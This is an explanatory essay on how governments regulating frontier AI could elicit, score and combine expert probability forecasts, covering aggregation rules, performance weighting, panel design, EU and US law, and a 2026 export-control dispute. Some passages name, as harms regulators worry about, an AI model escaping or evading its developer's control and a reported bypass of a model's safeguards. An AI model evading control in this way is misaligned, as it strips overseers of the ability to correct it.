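# How governments should use aggregated expert forecasts when regulating frontier AI

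## Forecast panels and the decisions an AI regulator has to make

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build. Governments in Europe and the United States now regulate these models, mostly out of concern about harms with few or no precedents, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, a large cyberattack that a model carries out without supervision, or a system that escapes its developer's control. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but for most of these harms there is little to count, so officials who want an estimate have to rely on people's judgement. One way is to ask many experts and practised forecasters the same question and combine their answers.

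### What a forecast panel is

A forecast panel is a group of people who each give a probability or range for the same precisely worded question. The organisers combine their answers into a single figure, the aggregate. This is often the median, the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs such a panel on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with exceptional forecasting records. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

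A question of this kind is useful only if everyone can later agree on whether the event happened, so its wording matters. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. The institute ruled that this did not count, because the models were already public and the question concerned initial release. A harder case came two weeks later, when another developer limited a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, as the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Whether a request that a company obeys counts as a restriction depends on the resolution criteria, the rules that organisers write in advance for deciding the outcome. The 50% is a probability for one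 exact event, and a minister would be wrong to read it as the chance of a general clampdown on AI.

### Calibration and scores

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 28 out of 40 events given a 70% chance should occur. A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration also isn't enough to make forecasts useful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

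Scoring rules grade each forecast once the outcome is known, rewarding both calibration and the willingness to move away from the average when there is reason to. Suppose a panel member gives a 70% chance that a government will restrict a release by 2030. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if a government restricts a release in time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Some authors add the same squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every Brier score. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In this example, it is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 if the restriction comes and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 if it does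 not.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ on rare events, which worry AI regulators most. Suppose two forecasters give a disaster probabilities of 1% and 0.1%. If the disaster happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. If it does not happen, both score close to zero on either rule. It therefore takes many questions to tell the forecasters apart. Even with 100 independent questions of this type, the chance of seeing at least one disaster is only 63% if the true rate is 1%, and about 10% if it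 is 0.1%.

Keeping score seems to improve forecasts on questions that resolve often. In *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future*, Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) draw on a decade of US-funded research to argue that people forecast better when they give numerical forecasts and someone tracks their accuracy. The research concerned geopolitical events, many of which resolve within months. Horowitz worked on one of the projects they cite.

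### Five decisions

Risk estimates could help a frontier AI regulator make at least five kinds of decision, which require different estimates.

The regulator must first decide which models to cover. Laws usually set this threshold by the amount of computation used in training, which a developer knows without testing the model for danger. The useful forecasts are of how many models will cross the threshold and how dangerous the models below it will be. When the European Commission published its code of practice for AI developers, the chairs who had drafted the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the EU's computation threshold within a few years.

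Deciding whether to delay or restrict a release is harder, because the regulator needs to know how much the chance of serious harm would change if the company waited or released the model to fewer people. A forecast of harm from AI in general by 2050 does not show this, because the harm might come from a different company's model, or the same capability might reach the public a few months later anyway.

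A regulator deciding whether to demand safeguards faces a similar problem on a smaller scale, since it wants to know how much a particular filter or access rule would lower the risk, and at what cost. To lift a restriction, officials need to estimate the risk again after the company has made its fixes, and to decide what level is low enough. If nobody sets that level beforehand, the company does not know what to aim for.

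Finally, a regulator has to divide staff and testing time among risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Poor forecasts do the least harm to this decision because it depends on how the risks compare with one another. A panel that overstates every risk by the same factor would still rank them correctly.

### What the law asks for in December 2026

The EU's AI Act gives the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models and order corrective measures. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Coverage depends mainly on the amount of computation used in training. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a model trained with more than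 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can also designate a model itself, which requires judgement.

The EU AI Act leaves the decision to restrict a model to officials' judgement. Under *Article 93* (European Commission edition), they may require safeguards when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. They may also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, subject only to the article's general test that measures be "necessary and appropriate". The article does not mention probability. Under *Article 90*, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts may alert the Commission when it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk. The panel must give facts and reasons, but it need not estimate a probability. According to the European Commission's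 *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials start with technical talks and turn to formal powers only if the talks are not sufficient.

The code of practice, a voluntary document that most of the relevant developers have signed as a way of complying with the Act, does call for probabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may do so in words, however, and one of the code's examples of an adequate estimate pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far, and the code expressly allows them to use probability distributions and aggregate forecasts for this. Forecast panels therefore already have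 a recognised place in European AI regulation, but a narrow one, because they would forecast when a capability arrives and not how much harm follows. The decision to release a model depends instead on risk tiers, which developers must define by what a model can do and may supplement with risk estimates. Developers may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable with a safety margin.

Three American states have passed laws that share most of their wording. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), although Illinois's duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin only in 2028. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.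 SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition.

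The definition therefore sets a threshold for the size of the harm but leaves its likelihood to judgement. A one-in-ten-thousand chance per year may well be foreseeable, but the definition does not specify whether it is material.

The state laws leave much of that judgement to the companies. Each large developer must publish a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois adds an annual outside audit. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, the auditor reports on the developer's internal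 controls and whether it complied with the law, but does not have to say whether the developer's estimate of the risk was right.

Existing forecasts would not easily fit these definitions. One LEAP question covers an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The statutes count serious injuries as well as deaths, set the damage figure a hundred times lower, and cover harm linked to a single developer's models. A panel meant to inform enforcement in California would have to base its question on the statute.

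The fifth instrument was the order of 12 June 2026, in which Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter, a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a regulation that applies where there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both require judgement and set no numerical threshold. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times carried as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic believed that a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order. It called the flaw narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone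 would stop nearly all new releases, but neither side had put a figure on the risk.

The restriction ended in the same way. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations for Mythos 5 after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June the department withdrew all the controls, citing its evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). An official later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). In the first days of the dispute, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), a commentary by lawyers, had urged the department to state publicly what the threat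 was, what would remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. A forecast panel could answer the last of these questions.

The order is no longer in force, but the laws behind it are. It is doubtful that they cover access over the internet, since the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who only sends prompts and reads replies has probably not received an export.

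None of these laws obliges an official to consult a forecast panel before acting. Other public bodies have worked with expert probabilities for decades. Central banks publish forecasts with ranges around them, climate assessments attach a stated likelihood to their findings, and intelligence agencies have rules for expressing how probable an event is. These practices developed under particular conditions. Central banks, for example, can check their forecasts against new inflation figures every month. The question is which of the practices would work for a regulator of frontier AI, where some of those conditions are missing.

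## Combining many forecasts into one number

Suppose a regulator asks five people how likely a particular model is to contribute to a mass-casualty attack within a year, and they answer 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 5% and 30%. Four common ways of combining these answers into a single figure give four different results.

| Rule | Calculation | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Take the middle answer | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Average the log-odds, then convert back | 1.5% |
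| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest answers, average the rest | 2.1% |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the answers, divide by five | 7.3% |

Only the geometric mean of odds needs explaining. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so 30% becomes 0.43 and 0.1% becomes about 0.001. The rule multiplies the odds of all m forecasters together and takes the m-th root, which amounts to averaging their logarithms:

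ln(p*/(1 − p*)) = (1/m) × Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

Here p* is the aggregate. For this panel the average log-odds are −4.16, which corresponds to odds of 0.0156 and a probability of 1.5%.

The choice of rule hardly matters when probabilities are moderate. If the five experts had said 40%, 50%, 55%, 65% and 80%, all four rules would give between 55% and 59%. For rare events, the results can differ by a factor of several hundred, and the arithmetic mean mostly reflects the highest forecast. Here the 30% forecast contributes 6 of the mean's 7.3 percentage points, so the mean would still be 6% if the other four forecasts were zero.

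### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one forecaster is right and nobody can tell which. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it for this reason. If each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right, there is a one-in-five chance that the 30% forecast is correct, so the total risk is at least 6%, however low the other forecasts are. An official who weighs the expected harm against the cost of acting needs an estimate that includes that 6%.

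Taking the geometric mean of odds averages the forecasters' evidence, because it averages their log-odds, and by Bayes' rule a forecaster's log-odds equal the log-odds they started with plus a term for the strength of what they have learned. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), illustrates how this differs from the arithmetic mean with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, finds nothing, gives that bed a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A second expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the arithmetic mean gives that bed only 50%, while the geometric mean gives it 95%.

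That works because both experts had looked into the question. Someone who carelessly gives a tiny probability has just as much influence. If the lowest member of the five-person panel said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.5% to 0.4%, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. An answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero.

Using the median or the trimmed mean assumes that extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes than information. These methods protect against a confused or strategic panellist. If the top forecaster wanted the regulator to act and said 60% instead of 30%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 13.3% and the median would stay at 1%. But the median would also stay at 1% if the top two forecasters both had good reason to say 90%. The LEAP figures on release restrictions were medians, and reporting only the median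 for this panel would show a 1% risk.

The forecasts alone can't show which assumption holds. Readers raised two cases under the essay that illustrate this. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a very good buy. In the second, ten people estimate their chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked the sequence up, found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says one in ten. The two sets of forecasts are identical, but the tenth person is wrong about the lottery and right about the virus. On an AI panel, the 30% forecaster may have misread the question or may have seen test results that the others haven't. The organisers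 can find out by asking for written reasons.

Another drawback of the geometric rule is that when a panel divides a risk into parts, the combined probabilities may not add up to 100%, whereas arithmetic means do as long as each expert's probabilities do. Suppose three experts forecast which of three developers will have the first serious incident, and each gives a different developer 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each developer about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The organisers can rescale the figures to 100%, but then the probability for one developer depends on whether they also asked about the others.

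### Extremizing

Any average gives the wrong answer when forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence that point the same way. Neyman's thesis gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Someone who sees it land heads once should put the probability of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If two experts saw the same flip land heads, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips land heads, it should be 3/4, but any average of their two forecasts is still 2/3.

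Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the aggregate closer to 0 or 1. The simplest version multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than one. Extremizing has a good record on questions that resolve within months or years. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a one-parameter formula of this kind on 69 geopolitical events with more than 1,300 forecasters, and it beat several widely used rules.

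Multiplying the log-odds pushes the aggregate away from 50%, which is often the wrong starting point. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) argues for measuring how extreme a forecast is from the base rate, the probability everyone would give before looking at any particular evidence. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%.

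For the five-person panel, the result depends mainly on the starting point. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 away from 50% lowers the geometric mean from 1.5% to 0.2%, while extremizing by the same factor away from a base rate of 0.1% raises it to 5.8%, about thirty times the first result. Nobody knows the base rate for a harm that has never happened, so the regulator would have to make one up.

It is also hard to decide how far to push the aggregate away from the base rate. In the simplest model that Lichtendahl and colleagues analyse, k forecasters share background knowledge worth s observations, and each has n private observations. The best aggregate is then k(s + n)/(s + kn) times as far from the base rate as the arithmetic mean is. For five forecasters, this factor is 1.67 if each one's private evidence equals the background knowledge, and 1.08 if it is ten times as large. Information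 that the forecasters share with one another but not with the regulator lowers the factor, and can make it right to pull the aggregate back towards the base rate.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, prove that averaging and then extremizing gives a better guarantee than averaging alone, provided that each extra expert adds less than the one before and whoever combines the forecasts knows the starting probability. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) suggests estimating that probability from many similar questions. Weather services and loan companies have many similar questions to use, but a regulator dealing with catastrophic AI risks does not, so it should not extremize those forecasts.

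### Choosing the rule before seeing the forecasts

If the regulator reviews any model whose estimated risk is 2% or more, the model in the example avoids review under the median and the geometric mean of odds, but not under the trimmed mean or the arithmetic mean. An official who has already seen the forecasts can get either result by choosing the rule, perhaps without realizing it, and a company whose model is reviewed can point out that another standard rule would have cleared it.

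The regulator should publish its rule for combining forecasts along with the question, including how many extreme forecasts it will discard and how it will treat a forecast of zero. The rule should depend on how the combined number will be used. The arithmetic mean suits a comparison of expected harm with the cost of a safeguard, especially when panellists disagree because they have incompatible theories of how AI will develop. The median describes the panel's central view fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how much risk the regulator is accepting.

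### Cooke's classical model

The rules so far give every forecaster the same weight. In 1988 Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed testing the experts and weighting them by the results. Their method, the classical model, is the best-known form of structured expert judgement, a formal procedure for eliciting, testing and combining experts' probability estimates. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes how it works.

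The analysts first write seed questions from the experts' own field. The analysts know the answers or will learn them during the study, but the experts do not. General-knowledge questions don't work because experts answer them no better than anyone else, and their scores don't predict performance in their own field. Every expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each seed question and for each question the study is meant to answer.

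The analysts then compute a calibration score. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins, and for a calibrated expert the true answers should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If an expert answers N seed questions and a share sₖ of the true values lands in bin k, which should have received a share pₖ, the analysts calculate

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

and look up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck. That probability is the score. A simplified version that counts only misses of the 90% range shows how quickly it falls. With ten questions, a calibrated expert has a 7% chance of three or more misses, 1% of four or more and 0.2% of five or more.

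An information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are by comparing the expert's distribution with a flat one across the whole plausible range. Someone who puts a proportion between 0.05 and 0.10 scores higher than someone who says 0.03 to 0.90. Within a study, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration.

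Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration falls below a cut-off. The analysts try different cut-offs and keep the one at which the weighted panel, scored as if it were one more expert, does best on the seed questions. They then take the weighted arithmetic mean of the forecasts. If only the 1% and 5% members of the five-person panel passed, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the aggregate would be 2.2%.

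Colson and Cooke's main example is a study of how much invasive species cost the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered thirteen seed questions, and their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Performance weighting, which gave weight to only two of them, raised the panel's calibration score from 0.044 under equal weighting to 0.928. The two methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the 90% ranges were 34% wider on average under equal weighting.

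### Whether weighting beats equal weights

The largest comparison supports weighting experts by their performance, though one of its authors invented the method. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies with 516 experts, of whom only 133 passed the usual 5% test of calibration. Researchers can rarely check the forecasts that matter, so Cooke and his colleagues set weights using about 80% of each study's seed questions, whose answers are known, and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies on calibration and information combined, but equal weights did better on calibration alone, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. The gain from performance weights came from narrower ranges, which are more informative but can miss the extreme outcomes a regulator may worry about.

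Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration should have landed in the top 5% of shuffles in two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20, so some experts are better at this than others.

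Identifying which experts perform best takes more seed questions than most studies ask. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the critics Bolger and Rowe, who think ten seed questions are too few and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In a 2018 panel on ice sheets, eight experts received weight under at least one choice of seed questions, and for seven of them that weight ranged from none to all of it depending on the choice. Peer ratings don't solve the problem, since Colson and Cooke report that they track years of experience and publications but not performance.

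Seed questions about AI would probably also violate the test's assumption that the questions are independent. A single unexpectedly strong model, for example, could raise most of the answers to twenty questions about next year's AI benchmark scores. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that when one surprise pushes many answers the same way, calibrated experts look badly calibrated. In simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three social-science studies, the main estimates implied that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

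A regulator could still use performance weights for technical questions when similar questions will be resolved soon, such as how long outside testers will need to get past a new safeguard. Deaths from AI-assisted attacks have no such similar questions. Colson and Cooke add that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, as an attack does. Equal weights are therefore the more honest choice for questions about these deaths.

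When forecasters give ranges, their forecasts can be combined by averaging either the endpoints or the probability distributions. Suppose one expert expects a dangerous capability between 2027 and 2029 and another between 2035 and 2045, each with 90% probability. Averaging the endpoints gives 2031 to 2037, mostly years that both consider unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) cites a check in which the endpoint method failed the 5% calibration test in 18 of 33 studies. Developers who use aggregate forecasts under the EU code of practice to estimate when a capability will arrive should average the distributions.

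### Discussion and independent answers

Panels can also combine their views by talking. The best-known structured form is the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s to forecast how technology would affect warfare. Forecasters first answer alone. The coordinators then send everyone the average, sometimes with anonymous reasons, and invite revisions, repeating this until the answers settle. Anonymity is meant to stop senior people from swaying the rest. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer's review for the foreign-policy organisation fp21, concludes that Delphi improves accuracy about as much as other group methods, most of which are quicker, and that the research on it is dated and inconsistent.

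Open discussion helps too. Scherer finds that groups generally forecast better than individuals, and that in the best groups members speak equally and no boss makes the decision. The gains shrink when overconfident members dominate. They disappear when the group starts from an overly optimistic figure, and cautious members may keep quiet to avoid looking like the pessimist. An AI regulator would risk that problem if it opened a meeting with the developer's own risk estimate.

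It is safer to collect private answers first, let the panel discuss them, and then collect private answers again. The regulator should keep both sets, since only the first records what people thought before they influenced each other.

### Forecasters who share sources and biases

Forecasts given privately can still have correlated errors. Experts who read the same papers, trained in the same departments or work for the same few companies will tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, averaging m forecasters reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.5, five forecasters are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and fifty are equivalent to 1.96, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

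Whom a regulator adds to a panel therefore matters more than how many people it adds. Suppose a panel has five machine-learning researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to theirs, perhaps an investigator of biological attacks, brings the error variance of the panel's average down to 0.44 times that of a single forecaster. With researchers alone, it would stay above 0.5 even if the panel had a thousand of them.

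## Disagreement between forecasters and uncertainty within each forecast

When a regulator averages its panel's probability distributions into one, the result can be wide because of disagreement or individual uncertainty. Disagreement is the difference between forecasters' central estimates, and individual uncertainty is the width of one forecaster's distribution.

### Two panels with the same spread

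Suppose a regulator is thinking of delaying a model that could help with cyberattacks. The delay would achieve little if a rival soon released an equally capable model, so the regulator asks five forecasters how many months that will take. On one panel, each forecaster expects 10 months, with a standard deviation of 4. On another, they expect 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 months, and each forecast has a variance of 8, or a standard deviation of about 2.8.

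If forecaster i's distribution has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the regulator gives all m forecasters equal weight, the variance of the pooled distribution is

V = (1/m) × Σ σᵢ² + (1/m) × Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is the average individual variance and the second is the variance of the individual means, which measures disagreement. To derive this, note that the average squared outcome under the pooled distribution is the average of σᵢ² + μᵢ². Subtracting μ̄² leaves the two terms. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, credit Wallis with deriving the formula for surveys of forecasters in 2005.

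| Panel | Average individual variance | Variance of the means | Pooled variance | Pooled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say 10 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

An official who saw only the pooled mean and standard deviation could not tell these panels apart, but they call for different responses.

On the divided panel, the lowest forecaster's 90% range runs from about 1 to 11 months and the highest forecaster's from about 9 to 19, if their distributions are bell-shaped. They can't both be well informed. Perhaps one has heard that the rival has finished training its model, and the other knows that the rival is short of chips. The regulator should find out who is right, by getting them to compare evidence or by paying someone to check. If the regulator learned which forecaster to trust, it could drop the other four, and the variance would fall from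 16 to 8.

The regulator gains nothing by choosing between the forecasters on the unanimous panel. Their uncertainty comes from things none of them knows, such as how well the rival's next training run will go. If waiting would do little harm, the regulator can wait for the result of that run. Otherwise, it needs precautions that make sense whether the rival takes 4 months or 16.

Real panels have both disagreement between forecasters and uncertainty within each forecast. Even if the regulator found the right forecaster, half of the divided panel's variance would remain, so the regulator would still need to take some precautions. Forecasters may also agree only because they rely on the same source.

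### Whether disagreement tracks uncertainty

Most surveys collect only a best guess from each respondent, so economists have often used the spread of the guesses to measure how uncertain people are. A few surveys also collect full probability distributions, which lets economists check this practice. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (begun in 1968) and the European Central Bank's equivalent (begun in 1999), respondents divide 100% probability among several ranges of inflation or growth.

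Clements and his coauthors, two of whom ran several of the studies they review, conclude that disagreement is not a reliable measure of uncertainty. The American evidence is mixed. Zarnowitz and Lambros found a modest positive link in 1987. Giordani and Söderlind found a stronger one in 2003, but critics objected to their fitting bell curves to answers that assigned probabilities to only two ranges. Rich and Tracy found a very weak link in 2010. Studies of the European Central Bank's survey have found little link, as did an early study of the Bank of England's survey. The link was strong once that study included the years of the global financial crisis, but largely because of the start of the crisis.

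Rich and Tracy also compared disagreement and uncertainty person by person in the euro-area survey, and found a link too weak to matter. Their data suggest this is because the width of a person's range depends largely on habit, while disagreement depends more on when the survey is taken. An AI regulator should therefore compare a forecaster's range with the same person's earlier ranges, because a wide range from someone who always gives wide ranges doesn't show that their uncertainty has risen.

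Lahiri and Sheng (2010) offer a theoretical reason for the weak link in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, showing that uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect from future shocks common to them all. Disagreement is therefore a fair measure of uncertainty in stable times but a poor one when a large common shock is possible. They found support for this in the American survey, although Rich and Tracy found that the link in the euro area was just as weak before the financial crisis as after it. For frontier AI, the possible common shocks include an unexpected jump in what models can do, which is much of what regulators worry about. Regulators should therefore be less reassured by agreement among AI forecasters than by agreement about next year's inflation.

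Officials who judge uncertainty only by how much forecasters disagree can underestimate or overestimate it, as the euro-area inflation survey shows. At the end of 2025, forecasters all expected inflation in 2026 to be close to the central bank's 2% target, but the range that each one considered possible remained exceptionally wide, according to the Banque de France. Its measure of individual uncertainty, which corrects for how far expected inflation is from the target, was in the top tenth of its values since 1999. In contrast, Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, finds that when forecasters expected inflation below 2%, they disagreed more the further below the target they expected it to be, while their average individual uncertainty stayed flat.

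Among consumers, disagreement even tends to fall as uncertainty rises. In *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty*, Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly American households split between optimistic and pessimistic answers about the economy from 1978 to 2019. This measure had a correlation of −0.63 with a standard index of economic uncertainty. In recessions, most households agree that things are getting worse, even though nobody knows how much worse. Gambetti and his coauthors also found that rising uncertainty led to lower output and employment only when consumers agreed. The data came from households choosing between a few set answers, so the result may not apply to experts. But after a serious AI incident, the members of an expert panel could similarly all agree that the risk has risen while each becomes less sure by how much.

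Individual forecasters' ranges are also unreliable. In *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, Rich, Song and Tracy found no correspondence between how uncertain euro-area forecasters were and how accurate they were. Clements found in 2014 that forecasters in the American survey were underconfident about the coming year and overconfident about the year after. Forecasts about AI often look much further ahead, so a regulator should suspect that their ranges are too narrow.

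### The 2026 survey on the economic effects of AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates disagreement between forecasters from uncertainty within each forecast. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers reweighted their answers to correct for experience and location.

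The survey described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all the freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios covered only what AI could do, and that regulation or the difficulty of fitting it into businesses might delay its use.

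On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecast for annual US growth up to 2030 was 2.5%, barely above the recent 2.4%. In the rapid scenario, they expected growth of 3.3%. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall in that scenario from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with roughly half of the fall due to AI and the rest to demographic change and other trends. The pooled distribution around that 55% median was wide, with roughly a one-in-seven chance that the share would fall below 45%.

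Karger and his coauthors then asked whether forecasters differ because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do to the economy. For several outcomes, respondents had given a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile twice, once for what they actually expected and once on the assumption of rapid progress. From these answers and each person's probability of rapid progress, the researchers worked out what that person must expect if progress is not rapid. They then split the pooled variance in the same way as for the invented panels, both between scenarios and between forecasters. The results for US growth and for the share of adults in the labour force were:

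| Source of the variance | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, labour force in 2050 | AI experts, labour force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome, given the scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
| Disagreement about the outcome, given the scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

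Most of the variance in the growth forecasts came from individual uncertainty, as it did on the unanimous panel. Nearly all of the disagreement was about the consequences of AI rather than its progress. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's future abilities but largely agree about the economics. The AI experts' forecasts for the 2050 labour force were the only ones in which disagreement outweighed individual uncertainty. Research into how companies change their staffing when they adopt AI would be most useful for those forecasts.

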